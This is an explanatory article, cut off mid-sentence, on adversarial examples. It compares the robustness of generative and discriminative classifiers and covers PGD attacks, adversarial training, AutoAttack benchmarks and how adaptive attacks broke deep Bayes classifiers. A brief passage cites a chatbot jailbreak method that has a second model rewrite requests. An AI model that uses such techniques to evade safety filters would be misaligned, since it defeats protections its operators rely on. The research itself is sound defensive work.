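# Adversarial robustness of conditional generative models compared with discriminative classifiers

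## Adversarial examples and the two ways to use a conditional generative model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the standard illustration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two photographs look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a neural network that names the object in an image, changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon" with high confidence.

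Most of the research since then has stayed with classifiers like GoogLeNet, but models that generate text or images also have adversarial examples. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) lists published attacks on speech recognisers, image captioning systems and MRI reconstruction software, where an altered input can make the reconstruction miss a tumour. Before comparing how easily these models and classifiers are fooled, we need to decide what counts as an error, because a paragraph or a picture can be wrong to different degrees. We also need to specify what we mean by "generative", because the word has two meanings that lead to different experiments.

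### Threat models and budgets

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change and by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and black-box when the attacker can only observe its outputs. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one chosen wrong output, and untargeted if any wrong output will do.

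The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how much an attacker may change an input. Suppose the input x is a list of n numbers and the attacker adds a change δ to it. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every entry at once, but each by at most ε. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the change, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), to at most ε, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few entries or small changes to all of them.

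A budget of the same size allows very different changes under the L-infinity and Euclidean norms. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to see, but the Euclidean length of the whole change can reach about 6.1. Neither norm is a model of human vision. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used L-infinity budgets in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and left better notions of visual similarity to future research.

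### How tiny changes add up

A linear model shows why a change of four brightness levels can matter so much. Let the model multiply each of the 150,528 values by a weight and add up the results to get one score. An attacker who wants a higher score adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative one. Each term then pushes the score upwards and nothing cancels. Goodfellow and colleagues give the total shift as ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight. For an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 4/255 per value:

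(4/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 23.6

If the score is the log-odds of a class, an increase of 23.6 can raise the probability of that class from about 1 in 22,000 (a score of −10) to above 99.999% (a score of 13.6).

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by 4/255, and every weight has size 0.01, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.06. The attack is nearly 400 times stronger solely because of its direction. This is also why training with noise is a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of ±ε per pixel, it misclassified 86.2% of their adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise.

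Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to explain their weakness. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie in different linear regions of a network, with significantly more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. So the linear sum correctly explains how small changes can accumulate in many dimensions, but it probably doesn't fully explain what happens inside a deep network.

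### Projected gradient descent

In a linear model the attacker can read the best direction off the weights. In a deep network the best direction changes from point to point, so the attacker has to search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and white-box access, so that the attacker can compute how the loss responds to each input value. An untargeted attack under an L-infinity budget runs as follows:

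1. Start at the original input x, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Training computes a gradient with respect to the model's weights; here the weights stay fixed.
3. Move every input value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: if any value has moved further than ε from where it began, set it back to the limit. For images, also keep it within the valid brightness range.
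5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, usually tens of times. Then restart from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

In symbols, each round computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient at the current point and Π is the projection. With a budget of 4, a pixel that starts at brightness 100 can end anywhere from 96 to 104. A single step with α = ε is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead lowers the loss for the chosen wrong output. For an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change back to length ε when it is longer than that.

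This search is not guaranteed to find the worst input. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is unproven, and it fails under gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Wiyatno and colleagues recount how several defences accepted at one major conference in 2018 turned out, shortly after the acceptance decisions, to depend on gradient masking. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still handles correctly under the strongest attack tried, is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the worst possible attack.

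The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples against the current model, trains on them, and generates new ones as the model changes. (Generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other, are a different technique.) Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem, choosing the weights that minimise the largest loss an attacker can cause within the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues, using the one-step attack, cut the error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Against stronger multi-step attacks, the best networks of Mądry and colleagues kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

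### Two meanings of "generative"

The older meaning comes from statistics. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) defines a generative classifier as one that learns the joint probability p(x, y) of an input x and its label y. Since p(x, y) = p(x|y) × p(y), this amounts to modelling what inputs look like for each label, p(x|y), and how common each label is, p(y). Bayes' rule then gives p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x) directly, or simply a map from inputs to labels. For example, a generative spam filter models what spam looks like, while a discriminative one learns only the boundary between spam and everything else.

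Ng and Jordan focused on how much training data each approach needs. The discriminative method had lower error when data was plentiful, but the generative method could approach its own lowest error with far fewer examples.

Today, a model is called generative if it produces complex output, such as a sentence, a picture or speech. A chatbot models p(reply | prompt), and a speech recogniser of the same design models p(transcript | recording). Both model the output given the input, an approach that Ng and Jordan classed as "discriminative". A translation system can therefore be generative in the everyday sense and discriminative in the statistical sense.

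*Using the Naive Bayes as a discriminative classifier* (2020) shows that naive Bayes, the textbook generative classifier, also works as a discriminative one, and concludes that the usual definitions of the two families overlap. For robustness, it is more useful to consider what the attacker perturbs and what output the user reads.

### Forwards and backwards

A conditional generative model represents the distribution of a rich output given a condition. For example, a model that draws pictures from captions represents p(image | caption). There are two ways to use such a model.

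Used forwards, a text-to-image model takes a caption and returns an image. The attacker perturbs the caption, perhaps by swapping a letter or adding a meaningless word, and succeeds if the resulting image is wrong.

Used backwards, a conditional generative model receives an image and a list of candidate captions, such as "a dog" and "a cat". The user computes how probable the image is under each caption, weights the results by how common each caption is, and picks the caption with the highest result. This is a generative classifier in Ng and Jordan's sense, with captions in place of labels. The attacker now perturbs the pixels and succeeds if the user infers the wrong caption. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) built such classifiers from neural networks that model images given a label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*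 (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) used the model types behind current image and text generators, which are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, and autoregressive models, which predict a text piece by piece.

Robustness results for one use of a conditional generative model do not carry over to the other, even when both use the same weights. For example, suppose a model draws from the same distribution of images whatever the caption. It is perfectly stable as a generator, because changing the caption has no effect on that distribution. When the model is used to classify an image by comparing the image's probability under each caption, every caption gives the same probability. The pixels therefore carry no information about the answer, and the model's robust accuracy cannot exceed that of a constant guess.

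The changes available to an attacker also differ. Pixels take many closely spaced values, so an L-infinity budget makes sense for them. If the condition is a recording, an attacker can also perturb it by small amounts. The smallest possible edit to a sentence is one character, and when the condition is one of ten class labels, there is barely such a thing as a small change. For a model conditioned on class labels, there is therefore little to study except the backward question.

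Early evidence on backward use was discouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether a model trained to capture what real data look like would resist adversarial examples. They used a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative network that can also infer labels. It misclassified 0.88% of ordinary handwritten digits, but 97.5% of adversarial ones when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers allowed that some other form of generative training might help, but concluded that "the mere fact of being generative is not alone sufficient". Five years later, however, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma reported that generative classifiers were more robust than discriminative ones on digits and on a two-class set of airplanes and frogs. Both experiments perturbed images and checked labels, so they don't show what happens when someone tampers with the condition.

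### When the output can be wrong by degrees

A classifier is robust at an input x if no change to x within the budget alters the label it assigns. The glossary of Wiyatno and colleagues defines adversarial robustness as resistance to misclassification, which excludes any model that does not classify.

Many of the models left out perform structured prediction: they predict an output with many interdependent parts, such as a label for every pixel of a street scene or the sequence of words in a transcript. One wrong word in a transcript of twenty is a different failure from twenty wrong words. The definition therefore needs a distance d between outputs, and robustness becomes a worst case:

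largest d(f(x), f(x + δ)) over all changes δ within the budget

A smaller value means a more robust model. The choice of d depends on the task. Kumar and Goldstein's suggestions include the overlap between regions for locating objects and the earth-mover distance (the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another) for distributions. If d is 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones, the definition reduces to the one for classifiers.

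Models that sample their outputs need a further adjustment. Two runs on the same prompt can differ with no attacker involved, so the comparison has to be between the output distributions before and after the perturbation. Suppose a language model answers a question correctly with probability 0.95 before a perturbation and 0.60 after it. The correct answer is still the most likely one, so a test of only the most likely answer would show no damage, even though the model's sampled answers are wrong eight times as often.

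The distance above compares the attacked output with the model's own clean output, but an attacker may care more about the distance from the correct answer. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018) sets up its attacks this way for models that predict a number. A model with poor clean outputs can be very stable by the first measure and still be far from correct.

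Once a distance between outputs is defined, robustness can be proved for rich outputs too. Such a proof, called a certificate, guarantees that no input change within a given budget can move the output by more than a stated amount. Kumar and Goldstein obtain one by running the model on many noisy copies of the input and returning the output with the smallest median distance to the rest. To move that output far, an attacker would have to move the outputs of most of the noisy copies, and a small input change can shift the proportion that move only by a known, limited amount. For an L2 budget equal to the standard deviation of the noise, the certified bound is three times the radius that encloses roughly 84% of the noisy outputs. For a budget twice as large, the radius has to enclose about 98%. Because the method relies on sampling, the guarantee holds with high probability (99% in their experiments)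 rather than with certainty.

A certificate of this kind bounds how far the output can move, but the mathematics does not determine how far is too far. For a classifier, the label either changes or stays the same, and *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that even a large shift in the raw scores may leave it unchanged. With a graded output, every shift counts as a change, and the attacker tries to make the shift as large as possible. The standard cannot be zero change because, as Nguyen and Raff observe, when a model predicts a quantity, its output should change somewhat when the input does.

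Researchers who want a success rate must therefore pick a cut-off. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) requires the output to deviate by at least θ, which can be chosen freely. If an attack shifts four predicted steering angles by 3, 6, 12 and 20 degrees, its success rate is 100% with θ at 2 degrees, 50% at 10 and zero at 25. In their defence, Nguyen and Raff tried to set the tolerance from the data. They find each training example's nearest neighbour and penalise the model only when its output varies by more than the difference between the two known answers. This is sensible for house prices, but it is much less clear how it would work for translation, where two correct renderings of a sentence can have hardly a word in common.

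## Why most research has used object recognition

Object recognition avoids most of the difficulty of judging graded outputs. The label is either right or wrong, so researchers don't have to choose a distance between outputs or a cut-off for success. This is a large part of why research on adversarial examples developed around image classifiers, though not the only reason.

### How lopsided the research is

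Researchers working on other tasks have pointed out this imbalance for years. *Houdini* (Cisse et al., 2017) noted that most methods for making adversarial examples worked only for classification. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) described extensive research on image classification but far less on object detection (drawing a box around each object) and semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel). It also noted that nobody had publicly released a segmentation model robust to L-infinity attacks. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), which tests 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, still describes reliability research as mostly about image classification. It says that Torchattacks and Foolbox, two software libraries of ready-made attacks, also focus on classification.

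These are judgements, not counts of papers, by researchers who were introducing attacks or tests for the neglected tasks and so had a reason to stress the neglect. In 2020 the website of RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, put the number of papers on adversarial robustness above 2,000 but didn't break it down by task. The point about software is more certain because anyone can check which tasks a library supports.

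The claim that most research has used object recognition fits the decade after 2013 best. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) already described a large and growing literature on attacking and defending language models. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists many attacks that make chatbots answer requests they should refuse, most of them from 2023 onwards, and a benchmark that compares 18 attack methods on 33 target models. So the imbalance persists within computer vision, but it probably no longer describes the whole field.

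### The benchmark on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The standard test measures a classifier's robust accuracy under an L-infinity budget, usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep object-recognition networks have adversarial examples. Much of the early research that followed had no security motivation, according to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). In 2017, Mądry and colleagues gave the field a standard setup, with PGD as the attack, adversarial training as the defence and, as Talluri recounts, a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

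Dozens of proposed defences followed, and many didn't work. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 that later attacks had shown to be weaker than their inventors reported. Inventors chose and tuned the attacks used to test their own defences, so a defence could seem good only because the attack was badly tuned.

In 2020 Croce and Hein removed that freedom with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. A third looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign the image to another class. The fourth makes random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that help. It doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. According to Talluri, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended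 models and found lower robust accuracy for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every entry. On its late-2020 leaderboard, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues kept 44% robust accuracy, only about two points less than they had reported. Three other published defences kept less than 1%. The accompanying paper, *RobustBench*, also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, so that developers don't just learn to beat AutoAttack.

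The latest figures below come from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, and the older ones from the 2020 leaderboard.

| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| CIFAR-10, best entry in 2026 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, best entry in 2026 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

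After more than a decade of work, an attacker can still defeat the best leaderboard model on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images with changes that people barely notice. The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, where the best undefended classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. Some of the gap between defended and undefended models comes from comparing different architectures. When Bunzel compared robust models only with undefended models of the same architecture, the robust models were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

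The newest leaderboard entry dates from 2024, but work on the benchmark continues. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) reached 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. They trained a classifier on 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model and pushed its internal features towards those of a diffusion model. Generative models therefore already help make discriminative classifiers robust, even when they don't do the classifying.

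The RobustBench leaderboard is of little help in comparing discriminative classifiers with those that use a generative model directly. Huang and colleagues explain that it excludes defences that rely on randomness or run an optimisation while classifying, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly takes a lot of computation. A diffusion model used as a classifier typically adds random noise to the image and then removes it once for each class, so the rule on randomness probably excludes most such classifiers.

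### What object recognition makes easy

The best evidence of why researchers chose this problem comes from Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the panda paper and the critique by Gilmer and colleagues. According to the critique, he, Shlens and Szegedy intended small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems.

Robustness is easy to evaluate in object recognition because one human label covers a huge number of images. If a person has labelled a photograph "panda", it's still a panda after any small enough change, so a computer can mark the classifier's answers without anyone looking at the altered images. This requires a task with one correct answer. A sentence has many good translations, so a program can't mark a new translation wrong just because it differs from the reference, and many different pictures fit the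 prompt "a dog on a beach". A person or a second model has to judge each output, and an attack might fool the second model as well.

Ziegler and colleagues at the non-profit Redwood Research trained a filter to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Although the filter had only two labels, no program could supply the correct one for a newly written story, so the researchers paid contractors to write continuations that fooled the filter and other contractors to confirm the injuries. Even with software that suggested word swaps, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to produce a continuation that fooled the filter, and 26 minutes after adversarial training.

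Whether a small change to the input is guaranteed to preserve the correct answer also depends on the kind of input. A faint disturbance to a photograph or recording doesn't change what is in the street or what the speaker said, so the correct segmentation or transcript stays the same. Text has no such guarantee, because changing one letter can turn "the patient is now in pain" into "the patient is not in pain", which changes the correct translation. Ziegler and colleagues observe that much of the work on attacking language models either has an automatic source of correct answers or assumes that small edits leave the answer unchanged. In image reconstruction, the correct output changes slightly whenever the input does. The translation and reconstruction examples are inferences from how those tasks work.

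Classifiers also have a loss that works with PGD and is closely linked to accuracy. PGD needs a quantity with a useful gradient, and accuracy doesn't have one because it stays constant until the predicted label changes. Attackers raise the cross-entropy loss instead, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct class. With ten classes, a loss above log 10 (about 2.3) means that p is below one tenth, so some other class must have a higher probability and the model's answer must be wrong.

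Speech recognition has no such link between the training loss and the error that matters, the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words. An attack on the training loss might make the correct transcript a thousand times less probable and still change only one word of the output. Cisse and colleagues argue that structured prediction is harder to attack partly because the usual surrogate losses have no known guarantee of tracking the task loss, and designing a good substitute takes expertise in each task.

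Segmentation has a related problem, even though each pixel gets an ordinary class label. An attacker wants to flip the labels of 100,000 pixels or more at once, but summing their cross-entropy losses concentrates the attack on pixels that are already misclassified. If the model gives a pixel's correct class probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p. A pixel that the model still gets right with p = 0.9 therefore contributes 0.1, while one that the attacker has already flipped, with p = 0.01, contributes 0.99. This doesn't matter for a classifier, which has only one label to flip. Croce and colleagues suggest that the harder attack problem might explain why so few groups had produced robust segmentation models.

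Object recognition also requires less computation, especially for adversarial training. Huang and colleagues run ten PGD steps to make each CIFAR-10 training example, which is practical for images of 32 by 32 pixels. For segmentation, Croce and colleagues needed longer training than usual and up to five attack steps per example. They cut the training time by up to a factor of six by starting from a classifier already robust on ImageNet. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* cites the computation required as a likely reason for the lack of large studies outside classification.

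It seems reasonable to infer that this extends to text and image generators. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a diffusion model refines a picture over many steps, so an attacker who wants gradients through the whole process has far more to compute. Attackers can sometimes do without gradients. Talluri cites one attack on chatbots that uses a second language model to rewrite the request and succeeds 60–80% of the time with about 20 queries.

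Shared leaderboards reinforced the focus on object recognition. Gilmer and colleagues took the large number of papers on small perturbations as a sign that measurable rules make follow-up research easier. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* likewise credits benchmarks with encouraging work on classifiers, and argues that other tasks get little of this incentive. A common standard is also harder to build for those tasks. The strongest attacks on object detectors are often tailored to one design, and adapting them to the benchmark's 61 detectors was impractical, so it uses generic attacks and aims only to rank the detectors. A leaderboard for generated sentences would need to standardize how outputs are judged as well as the attack. But the existing imbalance in research also shaped the leaderboards. RobustBench started with L-infinity and L2 attacks because researchers had already studied those most.

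### Real attackers and small perturbations

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that researchers had chosen a problem that was easy to evaluate but may not matter. They found well over fifty papers that used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a small limit. They looked for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only with changes nobody can detect, and found no compelling case.

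Real attackers usually have to preserve something other than similarity to an original input. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter needs the match to stay watchable, but viewers will tolerate heavy cropping. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement and can write it from scratch. Even the most common example in the literature, a stop sign subtly altered to fool self-driving cars, looks weak, because knocking the sign over would be far easier.

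To test the point, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence on that dataset. They changed the background pixels without limit but left the digit readable, and accuracy fell to 0%. In a second attack, which used no knowledge of the model, they drew a line at a random angle across the image and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

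They also described an attack that needs no perturbation, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Defences that reduce clean accuracy make this easier. By Bunzel's figures, the best undefended ImageNet classifier gets 9% of ordinary photographs wrong and the most robust one gets 21% wrong, so the attacker would need about eleven attempts on average against the first and five against the second.

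Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this last point, and the paper prints his dissent. He argued that the errors that small perturbations cause are predictable and repeatable and often work on several models, which makes them more useful to an attacker than a random mistake. Developers should therefore weigh the two kinds of error by how often they expect an attack. Suppose a fraction q of all inputs comes from an attacker who stays within the CIFAR-10 budget, and suppose the best undefended classifier gets every one of those wrong. It has the same overall accuracy as the best robust model when

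(1 − q) × 99.5 = (1 − q) × 93.6 + q × 75.28

which gives q ≈ 7.3%. The same sum for ImageNet gives about 16%. Below those rates the undefended model makes fewer mistakes overall. The calculation assumes, however, that attackers do use small perturbations, which is exactly what the critique doubts.

A better defence of the benchmark is that it sets a minimum standard for robustness. This argument is inferred from a principle that Gilmer and colleagues use to catch faulty evaluations: a stronger attacker can always imitate a weaker one. An attacker who may make any change that keeps a picture recognisable may also make a tiny one. A model that fails against tiny changes therefore fails the realistic test as well, and even the best classifiers still often fail against them.

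On this argument, robustness to small perturbations is necessary but not sufficient. Gilmer and colleagues saw little sign of the hoped-for progress on harder problems, because the best defences were trained directly on the benchmark's own attack and did not seem to resist other kinds. RobustBench's website gave a more hopeful view in 2020, citing research in which these defences helped with unfamiliar perturbations, transfer learning and interpretability. Later evidence supports the critics, at least on worst-case performance. In a benchmark that Talluri describes, 16 models were tested against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, and worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing.

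Robust classifiers also still sort pictures differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers placed in different classes, and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. The four classifiers matched individual answers 48.6–51.3% of the time. Their average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers can match each answer, so this result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the rest. The results for 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

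## Image likelihood models used as classifiers

A discriminative classifier can use any pattern that separates the training labels, even one that means nothing to a person. This may partly explain why even robust classifiers classify images differently from people. A generative classifier has to model the whole image, and in 2018 several research groups reported that this made it much harder to fool. Later attacks broke some of these classifiers, and success on handwritten digits did not carry over to photographs.

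### The argument from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns a generative classifier's image model, p(x|y), into a probability for each class:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) × p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the image under all the classes together, the sum of p(x|y) × p(y).

Any particular image has a tiny probability, so it is convenient to express that probability in bits. Each bit halves the probability, so 10,700 bits means a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁰⁰. If an image's probability is 10,700 bits under "cat" and 10,703 bits under "dog", the image is 2³ = 8 times as probable under "cat". A classifier that has only these two options and treats them as equally common gives "cat" a probability of 8/9.

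To change the classifier's answer from "cat" to "bus", an attacker has to make the photograph more probable as a picture of a bus than as a picture of a cat. If the model of buses is accurate, that should require adding features such as wheels and windows, not just a faint pattern of noise.

The same model might also detect attacks. Many researchers suspected that adversarial examples lie far from natural images, a view that Li and colleagues call the "off-manifold" conjecture. If so, p(x) will be unusually low for an adversarial example, and the system can reject the input. An ordinary discriminative classifier doesn't compute p(x), so it can't run this check.

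### Analysis by synthesis on handwritten digits

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran the most careful early test, described in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They trained ten variational autoencoders (VAEs) on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with one VAE per digit. A VAE has a decoder, which turns a short list of numbers (a code) into an image, and an encoder, which estimates a code for a given image.

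The Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) classifier searches for the code that makes each digit's decoder best reproduce the input. It tests 8,000 random codes per digit and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. A digit's score falls as the squared distance between the input and the reproduction grows and as the code becomes more unusual. ABS picks the digit with the highest score. It doesn't use the encoders at this stage, because an encoder is an ordinary neural network that an attacker could fool.

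Scoring by distance makes the classifier stable to a degree that can be calculated. Suppose the closest "3" that the decoders can produce is at distance 2 from the input, and the closest "8" is at distance 5. A change of Euclidean length ε can lengthen the first distance by at most ε and shorten the second by at most ε, so the "3" stays closer until ε reaches (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5. This example omits the penalty for unusual codes. Schott and colleagues included it and estimated that no change shorter than 0.69 could change the classification of the average test digit, compared with 0.48 in earlier work on a discriminative network. The estimate assumes that the search found the best codes, so it isn't a strict certificate.

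They then ran many attacks on each model and counted a digit as correctly classified only if every attack failed. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so an attack with an L2 budget of 1.5 can turn two pixels from black to white or change all 784 by about 0.05.

| Model | L2 budget of 1.5 | L-infinity budget of 0.3 | Any change to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded | 3% | 64% | 38% |
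| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS, pixels rounded | 39% | 77% | 82% |

Without any adversarial training, ABS did far better than the network of Mądry and colleagues on two of the three budgets, but its accuracy nearly collapsed under the third, the L-infinity budget. Rounding every pixel to black or white raised its L-infinity accuracy to 77%, but rounding alone also raised an ordinary network's from 0% to 64%. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white already, so a change of 0.3 rarely pushes one past the midpoint. Most of the L-infinity robustness therefore seems to come from the rounding, which also halved the accuracy of ABS under the L2 budget. Schott and colleagues defend the rounded version by pointing out that the network of Mądry and colleagues was trained at 0.3, and that the rounded ABS would have done clearly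 better at 0.35.

The errors of ABS also made more sense, since the altered digits that fooled it often looked to a person like something between two digits. The researchers then started from random noise and searched for an image that each model would call a "1" with over 90% confidence. The ordinary network and the adversarially trained one both gave that confidence to unrecognisable images, but ABS did not.

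The search inside ABS prevents an attacker from computing gradients directly. Schott and colleagues admit this may have given ABS an unfair advantage, although they estimated gradients numerically and designed an attack specifically for ABS. The method also didn't scale to CIFAR-10, where it classified only 54% of unaltered photographs correctly in a preliminary trial.

### Deep Bayes classifiers and the attack that broke one

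Li and colleagues built a faster version called deep Bayes. It keeps the encoder and samples ten codes per class, so it needs no search. They compared several ways of connecting the image, the code and the label. In the most robust design, a code generates both the image and the label. Their classifiers exceeded 98% accuracy on unaltered MNIST digits and 90% at telling airplanes from frogs.

Their claim of greater robustness was relative to discriminative networks without adversarial training. On MNIST, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the best design kept about 30% accuracy under PGD and the other three kept less than 10%. A variant of PGD with momentum reduced the best design's accuracy to 5%. On the task of telling airplanes from frogs, random guessing would get 50%. With a budget of 0.1 (about 25 brightness levels), the best design kept 66% under PGD and 38% with momentum, while the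 others kept between 14% and 26%.

Their classifiers could also reject an input if p(x) was unusually low, if the joint probability of the image and the predicted label was unusually low, or if the class probabilities looked unlike those for training images. When Li and colleagues attacked the classifier and its rejection test together, evading the test made the attack less likely to fool the classifier. They also found that attacks that didn't use gradients worked less well than PGD, and concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the robustness.

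In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed that these checks were not enough. They attacked the most robust design, whose score for each class is the sum of four terms. One term measures how well the decoder reproduces the image, another measures how well a second decoder predicts the label from the code, and the other two measure how probable the code is. They found that only the label prediction term differed much between classes, so they ran PGD on that term alone, averaging over 100 random codes instead of 10. The attack cut accuracy below 5% on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

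The comparison of the four terms in the score matters more than the final accuracy. The argument for robustness relies on how likely the image is under each class, but that part of the score hardly affected this classifier's decisions. The decisions came from a network that predicts labels, which an attacker can fool like any other such network.

The detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though the attack made no attempt to avoid it. The ten-class CIFAR-10 version uses features from VGG16, a discriminative network, because the fully generative versions classified fewer than half of the unaltered images correctly. Tramèr and colleagues therefore altered each image until its VGG16 features matched those of a clean image from another class, which fooled the classifier and the detector every time. On MNIST, each adversarial example worked in about 90% of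 runs. The failures in the other runs may come from the classifier's randomness. It also misclassified unaltered digits in 5–10% of runs, so an attacker could resubmit an unaltered digit until the classifier got it wrong.

Tramèr and colleagues did not test the airplane-and-frog classifiers, and they left trying their methods on ABS as an exercise for readers. ABS has no separate label predictor, so this shortcut can't be used against it.

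### Why likelihood training neglects the label

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, traced the problem to the training objective. Likelihood training makes the training images and their labels as probable as possible, which means reducing their total cost in bits. That cost has two parts:

−log₂ p(x, y) = −log₂ p(x) − log₂ p(y|x)

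The first part is the number of bits needed to encode the image, and the second is the number needed to encode its label once the image is known. If a model ignores the label and gives all ten classes equal probability, the second part is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. One of their models achieved 3.47 bits per value, or about 10,700 bits per image. Learning every label perfectly would reduce the total by only 0.03%, so modelling grass or fur slightly better reduces it more. A label can take far more than 3.3 bits if the model confidently predicts the wrong class, but a model avoids that penalty if it keeps the class probabilities nearly equal.

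Fetaya and colleagues used a version of Glow, a flow model, which turns an image into a code through reversible steps and can therefore compute the image's probability exactly. When trained just to maximize likelihood, the model classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They then reserved a small part of the code for the label and gave classification extra weight in training. Accuracy rose to 84.0%, but likelihood got worse, with the negative log-likelihood rising from 3.47 to 3.53 bits per value, or by about 184 bits per image.

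They found the same conflict in PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. Plain training gave 25.5% accuracy at 3.05 bits per value. Putting extra weight on the label raised accuracy to 85.8%, but also raised the bits per value to 3.34. Li and colleagues quote 72.4% accuracy for a PixelCNN++ conditioned on the class, so accuracy depends a good deal on how the model is set up.

The small value of the label also weakens detection. For a ten-class model to give the right class a probability of 99.999%, it is enough for that class to lead every other by

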